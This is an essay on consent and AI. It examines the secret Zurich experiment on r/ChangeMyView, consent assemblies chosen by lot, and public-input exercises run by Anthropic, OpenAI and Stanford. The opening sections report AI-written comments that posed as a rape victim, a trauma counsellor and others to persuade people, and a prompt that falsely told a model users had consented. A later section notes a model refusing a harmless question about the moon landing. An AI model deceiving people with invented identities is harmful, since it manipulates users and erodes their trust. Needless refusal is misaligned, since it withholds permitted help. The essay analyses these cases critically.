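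*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, describes how software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three groups. In the generic group, language models received only the post. In the personalised group, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third group, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

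Personalised comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent, and those in the forum's own style 9 per cent, compared with just under 3 per cent for human comments. Profiling people therefore made almost no measurable difference. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because the others were later deleted. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, and deletions were spread evenly, the three rates would fall to between about 4 and 8 per cent. They would still exceed the human rate, but by much less than the rates reported in the draft.

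Many of the comments used invented identities. The moderators' announcement to members, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

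In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments, taken from an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model to label the comments and checked samples by hand. They found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, and about 67 per cent either did so or referred to some aspect of the other person's identity. All of the first-person claims were false, because an AI has no race, job or childhood, though many were much more mundane than the claim to be a rape victim.

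The AI comments also contained more disagreement and more citations of outside sources than human comments in earlier studies of the forum, although Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare them with human replies in the same discussions. The paper's emphasis on confirmation bias is less convincing, because they found it in 24 per cent of comments, making it the fifth most common of the eight types of bias they examined. The archive does not record which comments were personalised, so it cannot show whether profiling led to more invented identities.

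The researchers falsely told one of their models that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Munger quotes this instruction from their plan in *do not worry about ethical implications*. Under the plan, a researcher would review each comment "before or shortly after" it appeared, so some people could have read a harmful comment before anyone checked it.

### The defence and the response

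The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university but did not inform members, including the people in the experiment, until 26 April, about 40 days later. They explained that they had waited to give the university time to respond.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but they argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that they also criticised earlier studies of AI persuasion for using artificial settings and, often, paid volunteers. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, so an experiment with consent cannot show how well a secret campaign would work. They added that their accounts posted only 10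 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averaged 7,000.

The researchers were right that secrecy let them learn something that asking for consent might have hidden. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, but that method cannot show whether real posters change their minds in a live debate. Still, an experiment can be valuable without people having agreed to be in it. The small number of comments shows how little of the forum the bots occupied, but it is a poor measure of harm, because someone who discusses their own assault with a bot posing as a survivor is deceived just as much however busy the forum is.

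The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. Ho reports that it warned the study would be exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding. The moderators say that the team had described arguments based on values in its application, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

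Afterwards, the committee issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. It judged the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, given their importance. It promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. The researchers later decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they made this decision voluntarily.

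Reddit reacted more strongly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The site suspended the accounts. Its filters had already caught 21 of the 34 accounts within their first two weeks and hidden their posts, although according to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Swissinfo reported that the canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling of users.

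Nobody has shown how much harm the experiment did to individuals, and the committee's view that the harm was minimal seems to rest on judgement rather than follow-up. Small exposures can have effects. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which asking people survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 per cent.

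The harm to the forum is easier to explain. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would affect every member, including the great majority who never received one of the comments.

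### Could the moderators have said yes?

The moderators say they would have refused. Other moderators might have agreed, so the question of what their agreement would permit remains. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that researchers need the consent of a community's authority before working there. The rule was first meant for rural communities, but she thinks it applies equally to schools and to Reddit's moderators, who have taken on a duty to protect the forum. If she had been on an ethics committee, she would have required the moderators' authorisation.

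Hurst does not think this would have been enough. Research without individual consent must also be low risk, have no alternative method and promise valuable knowledge. Researchers must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let them withdraw their data. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have meant the study was not low risk, although she admits she might not have foreseen it.

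The ban on undisclosed AI gave members reason to believe they were talking to people. If the moderators had secretly exempted the researchers, they would in one way have made matters worse, by helping to deceive the members who relied on the ban. The moderators also had no authority to let anyone compile profiles of members from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit.

If the moderators had approved the study openly, they could have announced that for four months some comments would come from AI accounts with invented identities, that anyone could mark a post as off limits, and that the researchers would contact everyone affected afterwards. A member who read this and posted without the mark would have come close to consenting individually, even without knowing which comments were fake. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, similarly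 suggests that when the details must stay secret, we can still ask people whether they accept that type of secret. The announcement would have made members warier and probably lowered the persuasion rates. But people who know that bots exist are a reasonable group to study, and the researchers could have reported the warning as a limitation.

### When researchers cannot ask everyone

Sen and colleagues offer a decision tree for studies that deliberately expose people to risks such as misinformation or bots. The first question is whether individual consent is possible. If it is, researchers must get it. If the scale of the study, the anonymity of its subjects or the public nature of a platform makes that impossible, researchers can seek consent from the group or community, give public notice, or ask an ethics committee for a waiver. Later questions cover deception, possible harm, and whether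 people should be told afterward and allowed to opt out. A moderator can sometimes represent a community, but individuals should still be able to opt out.

The framework is useful, but much depends on when consent counts as impossible. The Zurich team could have messaged every poster before replying, so consent was possible in practice, although asking would have changed the result. The framework also does not settle what happens when a community refuses, so a team that expected the moderators to say no could skip them and apply for a waiver instead. A better rule would require researchers to ask a community's representatives whenever they can reach them, and would bar ethics committees from waiving consent to get around a refusal. Sen and colleagues themselves say that nobody yet knows how to obtain effective consent from groups at a large scale.

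### What carries over to a worldwide product

Suppose a company plans to make its chatbot challenge users' political opinions by default, starting with a trial in a few countries. This is close to a cluster trial, and the rules about gatekeepers apply fairly well. An employer or a school could block the feature on its own accounts, but it could not consent on behalf of employees or pupils to let the chatbot infer their politics from old conversations.

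Public disclosure would be easier than in emergency medicine. The PolyHeme researchers had to hope that residents would hear about the trial, whereas a chatbot company can show every user a notice and publish what it learned afterwards. It would still need other ways to reach people who are affected but don't use the chatbot. As in the Havasupai case, users who let a company study their conversations to correct errors have not agreed to other research, such as a study of which religious groups are easiest to persuade. Those findings would also affect believers who have never used the chatbot.

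Doctors may skip consent in emergency research because an unconscious patient cannot answer. That justification does not apply to the company's test, because its users can answer. If many of them would refuse, that is a reason not to run the test on them.

Zurich's committee could only advise, but many companies can test a product without asking any outside committee. In 2012 Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week to see whether the users' own posts would change. It treated their acceptance of its data policy as informed consent.

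The biggest difference is that a worldwide product has nobody who can refuse on behalf of its users. The Havasupai had a tribal council, and a village in a trial may have a recognised head. Even the members of r/ChangeMyView had moderators, who could not undo the experiment but filed a complaint, published the list of accounts and left the comments up so that people could see what the bots had told them. A chatbot's users would have no one to do this for them unless somebody created that role and gave its holders access to what the company was doing.

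## Assemblies chosen by lot that would consent for a population

Ordinary people chosen by lot could be given the power to refuse consent on behalf of a chatbot's users. Governments already use deliberative mini-publics, groups chosen by lot to resemble a population, to study questions and make recommendations. The larger ones are usually called citizens' assemblies. Ireland has held them on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France one on climate change. Kyi and colleagues propose a version called a consent assembly, which would grant, refuse or set conditions on consent for everyone it represents.

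### How a consent assembly would work

The process starts with a written request, either from a company about its own practices or from a regulator about something many companies do. The request must cover what the company wants to do with people's data, why, and what the effects might be. A neutral body then organises the assembly. That body could be a national data protection authority, perhaps helped by charities that have run mini-publics before.

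Organisers usually choose members in two stages, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026). They first invite a large random sample, typically 10,000 to 30,000 people, and those who say yes form a pool. A second lottery then draws between about 30 and 200 members from the pool, so that the panel matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and income. Kyi and colleagues would also match the panel to the population on attitudes to privacy.

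The members first hear from the company, which presents its case and answers questions, and from independent lawyers and engineers, who offer other views. They then deliberate in small groups and full sessions with a neutral facilitator. They can also negotiate, for example by agreeing only if the company deletes the data after a year. To keep the number of assemblies manageable, each one would consider a purpose, such as advertising, instead of a single company.

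A decision needs the support of at least 75 per cent of members. The assembly can accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. If it rejects the request, the company has to revise its proposal and bring it to another assembly. If the members split 60 to 40, neither side reaches the threshold. The safest reading is that the company then has no permission, as when a group cannot resolve its contradictory votes.

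Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Kyi and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn decisions into codes of conduct under the GDPR, and that legislators might one day make an assembly's consent a separate legal basis for using data. Without such measures, companies and regulators could depart from a decision, but would have to explain why and consider holding another assembly. The assembly would then be a form of consultation, much like the weaker reading of free, prior and informed consent.

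Individuals could opt out of the assembly's decision. When the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with new members would decide again.

### A fictional refusal

Kyi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented cases. In one, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for pictures their users have uploaded, to train a generative AI model. The users once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they could not have predicted this use. The platforms cannot ask everyone again, because some users have deleted their accounts and some people in the pictures never had one. The platforms are worried about the legal risk, so they request a consent assembly.

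The data protection authority surveys several thousand people and invites both those who have uploaded photos and those who have not. It also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have harmed these groups. The members ask how the training works, what the model could produce and what would prevent misuse. They refuse, mainly because the users' original agreement did not cover a technology the users knew nothing about. The platforms may ask again about pictures that people uploaded after learning of generative AI.

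No such assembly has ever met. The cases are speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine a future arrangement in detail to see what it would need. An expert on mini-publics checked that the cases were realistic, but the researchers chose the refusal themselves, so it is no evidence of what real members would decide.

It is also hard to say what should have happened if the general assembly had accepted and the separate one had refused. Kyi and colleagues suggest applying a subgroup's decision to the people it represents. That works for a setting that can differ from user to user, but the start-up is training one model, so it would have to find and remove every picture of a woman from the training data.

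### From data to behaviour

The proposal is about data, but an assembly could also consider how an assistant behaves with users, such as whether it should, by default, alert a relative when a user seems at risk of harming herself.

If an assembly refuses to let a start-up use pictures, nobody loses anything they had, but if it refuses the alerts, some people may come to harm that an alert would have prevented. In deciding on the alerts, the members would have to compare two defaults that each fail some people, and the 75 per cent rule, like a veto, would favour the existing one.

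It is also harder to say what the members would be agreeing to. A company can write down which data it will use, but an assistant will sometimes send an alert when it should not. If 1,000 of an assistant's 10 million users are in danger, and it detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it sends 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Members would need to hear both that it "catches 90 per cent of people in danger" and that it raises 11 false alarms for every real one, because they might vote differently if they heard only one of these figures.

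Behaviour is easier to judge in one respect, because members could use both versions of an assistant for a few weeks before voting. This would teach them more than a presentation could, but they could not test rare events such as these alerts for themselves.

### Who is in the room

A panel chosen by simple lottery, like a random group of proxies, can miss a minority altogether. A random panel of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of containing nobody from a 2 per cent minority. Organisers therefore stratify the panel by setting quotas for particular groups. A quota of two seats would guarantee the minority a voice, but two members cannot block a decision by themselves because blocking takes 26 votes out of 100.

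Quotas also correct for differences in who volunteers, but only on the characteristics the organiser has thought of. Suppose AI enthusiasts make up a fifth of the population and are three times as likely as others to accept an invitation. They would make up 43 per cent of the volunteers, and quotas for age and gender might not correct this. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) adds that quotas on single characteristics do not protect combinations of them, so a panel with the right number of women and of young people may still have too few young women.

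The quotas can make the lottery unfair to individual volunteers, and older selection methods did not guarantee everyone in the pool a minimum chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes newer algorithms that make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

A panel that resembles the whole population may include too few of the people most affected by its decision. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, reports that some scholars want climate assemblies to include more of these people, such as coastal communities and oil workers. People who have been suicidal, and relatives who have received such a call, would have much to contribute to a panel on alerts. Giving them extra seats would make the panel better informed but less representative. It might be better to have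 them speak to a representative panel and leave the voting to its members.

### What high agreement is worth

Kyi and colleagues note that members of mini-publics usually agree. Their figures come from *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023), a study of 11 European citizens' assemblies on climate change. Average approval was 93 per cent across the 306 recommendations with a known approval rate, and three-quarters of these had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

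These figures probably overstate how much the members agreed. The 306 recommendations all involved reducing consumption, such as by restricting flying. The researchers left out proposals that fewer than half the members supported. The Austrian and Luxembourg assemblies aimed for consensus, so their approval rates were close to 100 per cent. In the British votes, the researchers ignored members who were unsure. By that method, if 45 of 100 members say yes, 15 say no and 40 are unsure, approval is 75 per cent.

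Some of the recommendations the members agreed on were clearly strong enough to be worth opposing. In the German assembly, 94 per cent wanted to prohibit the marketing of products that are unhealthy and bad for the climate, and in the Spanish one 93 per cent wanted to cut the standard working week to 30 or 32 hours. But their decisions were not binding, which made agreement easier, since members could back a shorter week and leave someone else to decide whose pay would fall. Lage and colleagues also point out that assemblies have less time and expertise than governments to work out side effects.

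High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. It would be stronger evidence if members still agreed when the recommendation included what people would have to give up. For example, 95 per cent of a panel might support "The assistant should protect users in danger", but fewer might support "The assistant should alert relatives even though most alerts will be false", which is the question the company needs answered. Members of a consent assembly would also probably agree less than members of a climate assembly, because they would vote on someone else's request instead of proposals they had drafted themselves.

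### Changing minds and resisting spin

The evidence that deliberation can change people's opinions is clearer. In a Deliberative Poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample answers a survey before and after a few days of briefings and discussion. Japan held one in 2011 on whether to replace its state pension system with individual investment accounts. Support for the accounts fell from 69 to 29 per cent, apparently because participants did not want to carry the investment risk.

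A 40-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The explanation makes it plausible that people had understood something new, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they were following the briefing materials or each other.

Kyi and colleagues say that members of citizens' assemblies can see through powerful organisations' attempts to frame an issue in their favour. An experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, published in 2003 as *Framing and Deliberation*, suggests that this depends on whom people talk to. Participants read an article on campaign finance reform that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests. This emphasis still swayed those who then discussed the article only with people who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both versions.

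The members of a consent assembly all hear the same presentations. If these reflect the company's point of view, discussion among the members may do little to correct it. An organiser who wants the members to resist spin should therefore have capable critics of the company speak to them.

### Why should everyone else go along?

Even a well-run assembly informs only its members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont sees this as a reason not to give mini-publics such as these the power to decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that letting an assembly decide for everyone else is not justified by its members' time to think or by their resemblance to the public, even if people trust it for those reasons.

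A panel chosen for good judgement need not be a cross-section of the public. Experts might judge better, and so might a panel that left out anyone likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. If the panel is meant to resemble the public, it may stop doing so once it deliberates. The Japanese sample resembled the public at first, when 69 per cent of it supported individual accounts, but by the end most of its members disagreed with the public. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to claim that such a panel still speaks with the people's voice.

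The members also disagree among themselves. All 100 may hear the same evidence, but a user who hears that 80 of them accepted a default does not know whether she would have agreed with the 80 or the other 20. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match their own interests, values and aims. Someone who knows nothing about pensions can therefore sensibly follow a party whose values she shares without deferring blindly.

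Lafont goes slightly too far in claiming that an outsider has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. If the panel is representative and a user has no idea how she would have voted, there is an 80 per cent chance that she would have joined the majority. But most people know something about their own values. Suppose 25 of the 100 members care strongly about privacy, and 10 of them accepted the default, as did 70 of the other 75. The total is still 80, but a user who cares strongly about privacy would probably have voted no. If the organiser publishes the votes by group, she can see this and will have a good reason not to follow the panel.

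### Reasons, referendums and advice

A panel can publish its reasons so nobody has to follow it blindly. A Japanese worker could read that the participants were worried about investment risk and ask herself whether she shared that worry. Lafont replies that she would then be trusting herself and not the panel. This is good for her, but it does not help the many people who will never read the report.

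Another reply is to let everyone vote afterwards. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) recounts that a referendum ratified the change in 2018. About two-thirds of voters were in favour, so the decision did not depend on whether the assembly could speak for the country. In the assembly, 64 per cent of members had voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, too few for that recommendation to pass under the 75 per cent rule of a consent assembly.

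Lafont warns that a referendum can also go wrong if voters copy the panel without looking into the question. If this raised support for a measure from 65 to 80 per cent, the measure would look more popular than it was. A chatbot company has the more basic problem of having no electorate. It could put the question to users in its app, but non-users would not see it, and someone with three accounts could vote three times.

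Other philosophers and political scientists want to involve more people in the deliberation itself. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of a debate about Lafont's book of that name, reports that Mark Warren would hold many mini-publics on different issues, so that people could follow the ones they care about and trust the others. Fishkin proposes a national holiday on which many mini-publics would discuss one issue, which seems excessive for a decision about a chatbot's default settings.

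Lafont does not object to advisory mini-publics. If a minority opposes a default and most members of a representative panel come to agree with it after hearing the evidence, the minority can cite the panel's judgment to challenge the majority, rather than just insisting that it is right. An advisory panel would suit a chatbot company well, and AI companies have already asked members of the public for their views, but asking people for advice is different from getting their consent.

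### Consent or a forecast

Lafont's argument is about self-government, and consent can require less. She says that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds. They may still have consented to the dictator's decisions. A panel, like a data fiduciary, could therefore consent for everyone who had knowingly authorised it to do so. But a lottery appoints the members without asking the people they are supposed to represent.

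Without that authorisation, the panel's yes is a forecast of what the population would say if it were informed. Unlike a patient's consent, this forecast has a margin of error. If 75 members of a simple random panel of 100 say yes, the share of the informed population that would agree is probably between about 66 and 84 per cent.

A panel's forecast can also be accurate even if the public doesn't accept the panel's authority. Lage and colleagues describe a French study which found that the country's climate assembly was broadly representative and that most of its proposals had strong public support. It also found that the public distrusted the assembly and did not see it as representative.

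Unlike a forecast, a consent assembly could question the company, demand better terms and turn it down. Kyi and colleagues compare such an assembly to a trade union. The comparison fits its bargaining role, but workers usually choose to join a union and can vote out its leaders.

Kyi and colleagues also suggest a more modest version, in which the assembly recommends a default and each person can accept or change it. This is easier to defend because the company gets a well-informed way to choose the default, and users keep control over what concerns only them. It would not be consent by the population, and affected non-users would have no setting to change, but the assembly would at least have represented their interests when deciding what to recommend.

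### Running one for a worldwide product

A typical citizens' assembly has about 100 members, who meet for five to thirty days over several weeks or months, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). IO+'s *Citizens' Climate Assembly* (2025) describes a Dutch assembly on climate change that brought together 175 people for seven weekends. That is about 2,450 days of members' time, not counting staff and experts. A company with a billion users could afford this, but a start-up probably could not. For simpler questions, 15 people could meet for a day or two. Kyi and colleagues also suggest saving money by meeting online with an AI moderator, though an assembly judging a company's chatbot should not use that chatbot as its moderator.

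Control of the agenda may matter more than cost. In the proposal, only companies and regulators can request an assembly, so users who dislike an existing default have no way to start one. The climate assemblies suggest that the agenda can affect what an assembly recommends. Finland's ministry asked 33 people to comment on measures it had already selected, while the French assembly had a broad target to meet. Lage and colleagues found seven recommendations for reducing consumption from the Finnish assembly and 59 from the French one. The French assembly was also much larger and longer, so the agenda cannot explain the whole difference. One remedy is to let people demand an assembly by petition. Another is to have a standing council of citizens pick the topics for temporary assemblies, as the German-speaking region of Belgium does.

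A company could also keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose 70 per cent of an informed population would say yes, which is below the 75 per cent threshold. A random panel of 100 would still reach the threshold about 16 per cent of the time. If the company could go to five panels, the chance that at least one would say yes is 59 per cent. A rejected company should therefore have to change its proposal substantially before it can ask again, and someone else should judge whether it has.

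When an AI system is used across borders, it is unclear whom a panel should resemble. The European Union has held a panel of 200 people from its member states, whose recommendations needed 70 per cent approval, but those people share a parliament and a body of law. The Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world in 2021 to discuss climate change, so a worldwide panel is possible with enough interpreters. However, it had no government to report to, and neither would a worldwide panel on a chatbot. If the organiser drew 200 members from the whole world, only about 30 would use ChatGPT in a given week. If it drew them from users alone, nobody would represent affected non-users. Separate quotas would solve this, but a lottery cannot determine how many seats each group deserves, so somebody would have to decide.

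Finally, the product may change before the members have finished, as the quick change in the default for OpenAI's dots suggests. An assembly that met for seven weekends, one every fortnight, would take almost three months even if its members had already been chosen, so holding a new one for every update is unrealistic. Members could set limits that outlast particular models, such as a rule that no assistant may contact a third party unless the user has switched this on. The company would then need a new decision only when it wanted to cross one of those limits.

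## What AI developers have asked the public so far

Several AI companies have asked samples of the public how their models should behave, though no AI company has put a decision to a consent assembly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had suggested. OpenAI edited its rules for ChatGPT after surveying people in 19 countries. Stanford University has run public forums for Meta and other companies.

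A company that consults the public may get opinions, advice or consent. A patient who tells a hospital that its food is terrible is giving an opinion. If she joins a committee that recommends new menus, she is giving advice, which the hospital can ignore. She has not consented to an operation by doing either.

Four questions help to show what a company has obtained: whether participants could refuse deployment, whether they set the agenda, whether they included affected non-users, and whether their answer bound the company. People who cannot refuse, or whose refusal the company may ignore, can give only opinions or advice. Their advice may also miss what matters most if the company picks the questions or leaves out people like Peter, whose sister's chatbot keeps notes on him. Even if the answer to all four questions were yes, that would not establish consent, because the participants might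 have no authority to speak for everyone else. Lafont makes this argument about assemblies chosen by lot.

### Rules suggested by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. For each of many prompts, a model then selects whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices help train the final system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried the method with principles from outside the company. The Project looks for ways to give the public a say in new technology.

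For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

The organisers removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Many of their reasons were uncontroversial, such as duplication or nonsense. But they also removed statements they considered irrelevant or infeasible, including one that AI should report illegal activity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, reports that another removed statement would have kept people with criminal records from using AI. That may be a bad idea, but it concerns deployment, and participants could only make suggestions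 about how the chatbot should talk, not about who should have it.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted. It found two. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a random member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

score = *P*(agree, group A) × *P*(agree, group B)

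If 99 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one like a rule, about 85 per cent of all participants agree with it, given the group sizes Polis found. But the rule scores only 0.59, well below the cut-off of 0.723. A rule that 86 per cent of each group likes scores 0.74 and is included. The method therefore protects a minority that votes as a bloc on many issues, but does little for people spread across both groups who object to a single rule. If 5 per cent of each group object to a rule, it still scores 0.90. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) rightly calls the process a kind of majority rule.

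The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did this to make training more likely to work, not because of any view about how much agreement is enough. The number of ideas in the company's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

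After the researchers had merged similar statements, the public constitution contained 75 principles, according to a comparison by Anthropic (2023). About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It left out two statements that divided the groups, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Including only statements that nearly everyone likes produces agreement, but it leaves out the disputes that most need a decision.

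### What happened to the rules

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other using Anthropic's. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

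The public model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People apparently wanted an assistant that stayed neutral rather than one that agreed with them.

The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also admits that it used the same training prompts for both models, which was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

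Neither model became a product, but *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) explains that Anthropic took one principle from this research, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and added it to Claude's constitution. This is the clearest case of public input changing a widely used model. Anthropic still had control, since it chose one principle out of 75 and could remove it later.

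In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a 79-page constitution that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended behaviour. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new document does not mention the public experiment and includes none of its lessons. The essay leaves out the disability principle of 2024, so it goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic's product team ignored the results. But the experiment did not oblige Anthropic to consult the same people, or anyone else, before rewriting the constitution.

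In 2026, Anthropic consulted religious thinkers, beginning with Catholics, and planned to include other faiths, according to a news report reposted by Currier (2026). These thinkers may well give better advice than a survey would, but Anthropic chose whom to ask.

Of the four tests, the 2023 experiment did best on agenda-setting, because participants wrote the rules themselves. It did worse on affected non-users, because the organisers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. They screened people this way because participants in earlier trials had submitted off-topic statements. This was a sensible way to get usable rules, but it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI and might still be affected by it.

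### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying others to design procedures for democratic input. In May 2023 it offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments, and said that the results would not bind it for the time being. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), by Konya and colleagues, describes one of the funded projects. The team asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants answered questions and rated each other's answers, GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft guidelines, and experts and the public revised them. Between 75 and 81 per cent of people supported the final versions. A round took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

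*Chain of Alignment* (2024) developed the idea further by having the public set the goals and experts write the detailed rules for meeting them. This seems sensible for a subject like mental health, where most people know what they want from an assistant but not which wording would help someone in a crisis.

After the grants, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, as OODA Loop reported. The team's main exercise so far concerned the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

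OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings without reading the Model Spec. A separate AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for differences between the two sets of rankings. Researchers and a second AI system then suggested changes to the Model Spec that might reduce those differences.

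People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. It might therefore have agreed with people because it had learned what they like, even where the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI had also selected the prompts and generated the answers, so participants who thought the right answer was missing could say so only in their comments.

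The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to make. They clarified the rules on political content, but LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that they did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable but limited. People had judged single answers without considering that someone might use the model to target political messages at millions of voters, or that children might get access to erotica. They might have ranked the answers differently if they had considered those risks.

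That is a good reason to treat the rankings as opinions rather than considered advice, and to tell participants about the risks and ask again. OpenAI did not do this or show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant.

OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI sets the top rules for everyone, and neither users nor other companies can override them. They can change the defaults, which rank lower. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of, where a collective decision matters most.

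*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the follow-up work that pairs contested prompts with criteria that members of the public wrote for judging the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted how other people would rank answers, and they differed between models in the GPT-5 family. Outsiders can use the dataset to see why a crowd preferred one answer, and perhaps to check whether a new model has drifted from what people said they wanted. But OpenAI is still free to release a model that scores badly.

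### Stanford's forums for Meta and other companies

Most participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises never spoke to each other, whereas Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brings people together to talk, using the format of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls.

The first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* puts their number at 1,545. According to Democracy Technologies, they attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and the other on how chatbots should interact with people. A second forum a year later dealt with AI agents. Its questions, reproduced in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, included how agents "should" provide proactive, personalised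 experiences. The question presupposes that agents should be proactive, so a participant who thought they should not be proactive at all would have had to reject it before answering.

In November 2025 the lab held a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, in which a sample of 503 people from the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports that participants welcomed agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more willing to give agents freedom if users had to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred to tell it about their culture rather than let it guess from their language or location.

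One of Meta's headings for these findings uses the word "consent" to mean a user's approval of what an agent does for her. This individual consent is worth having, but an agent that asks Peter's sister before sending her email about his depression still hasn't asked Peter.

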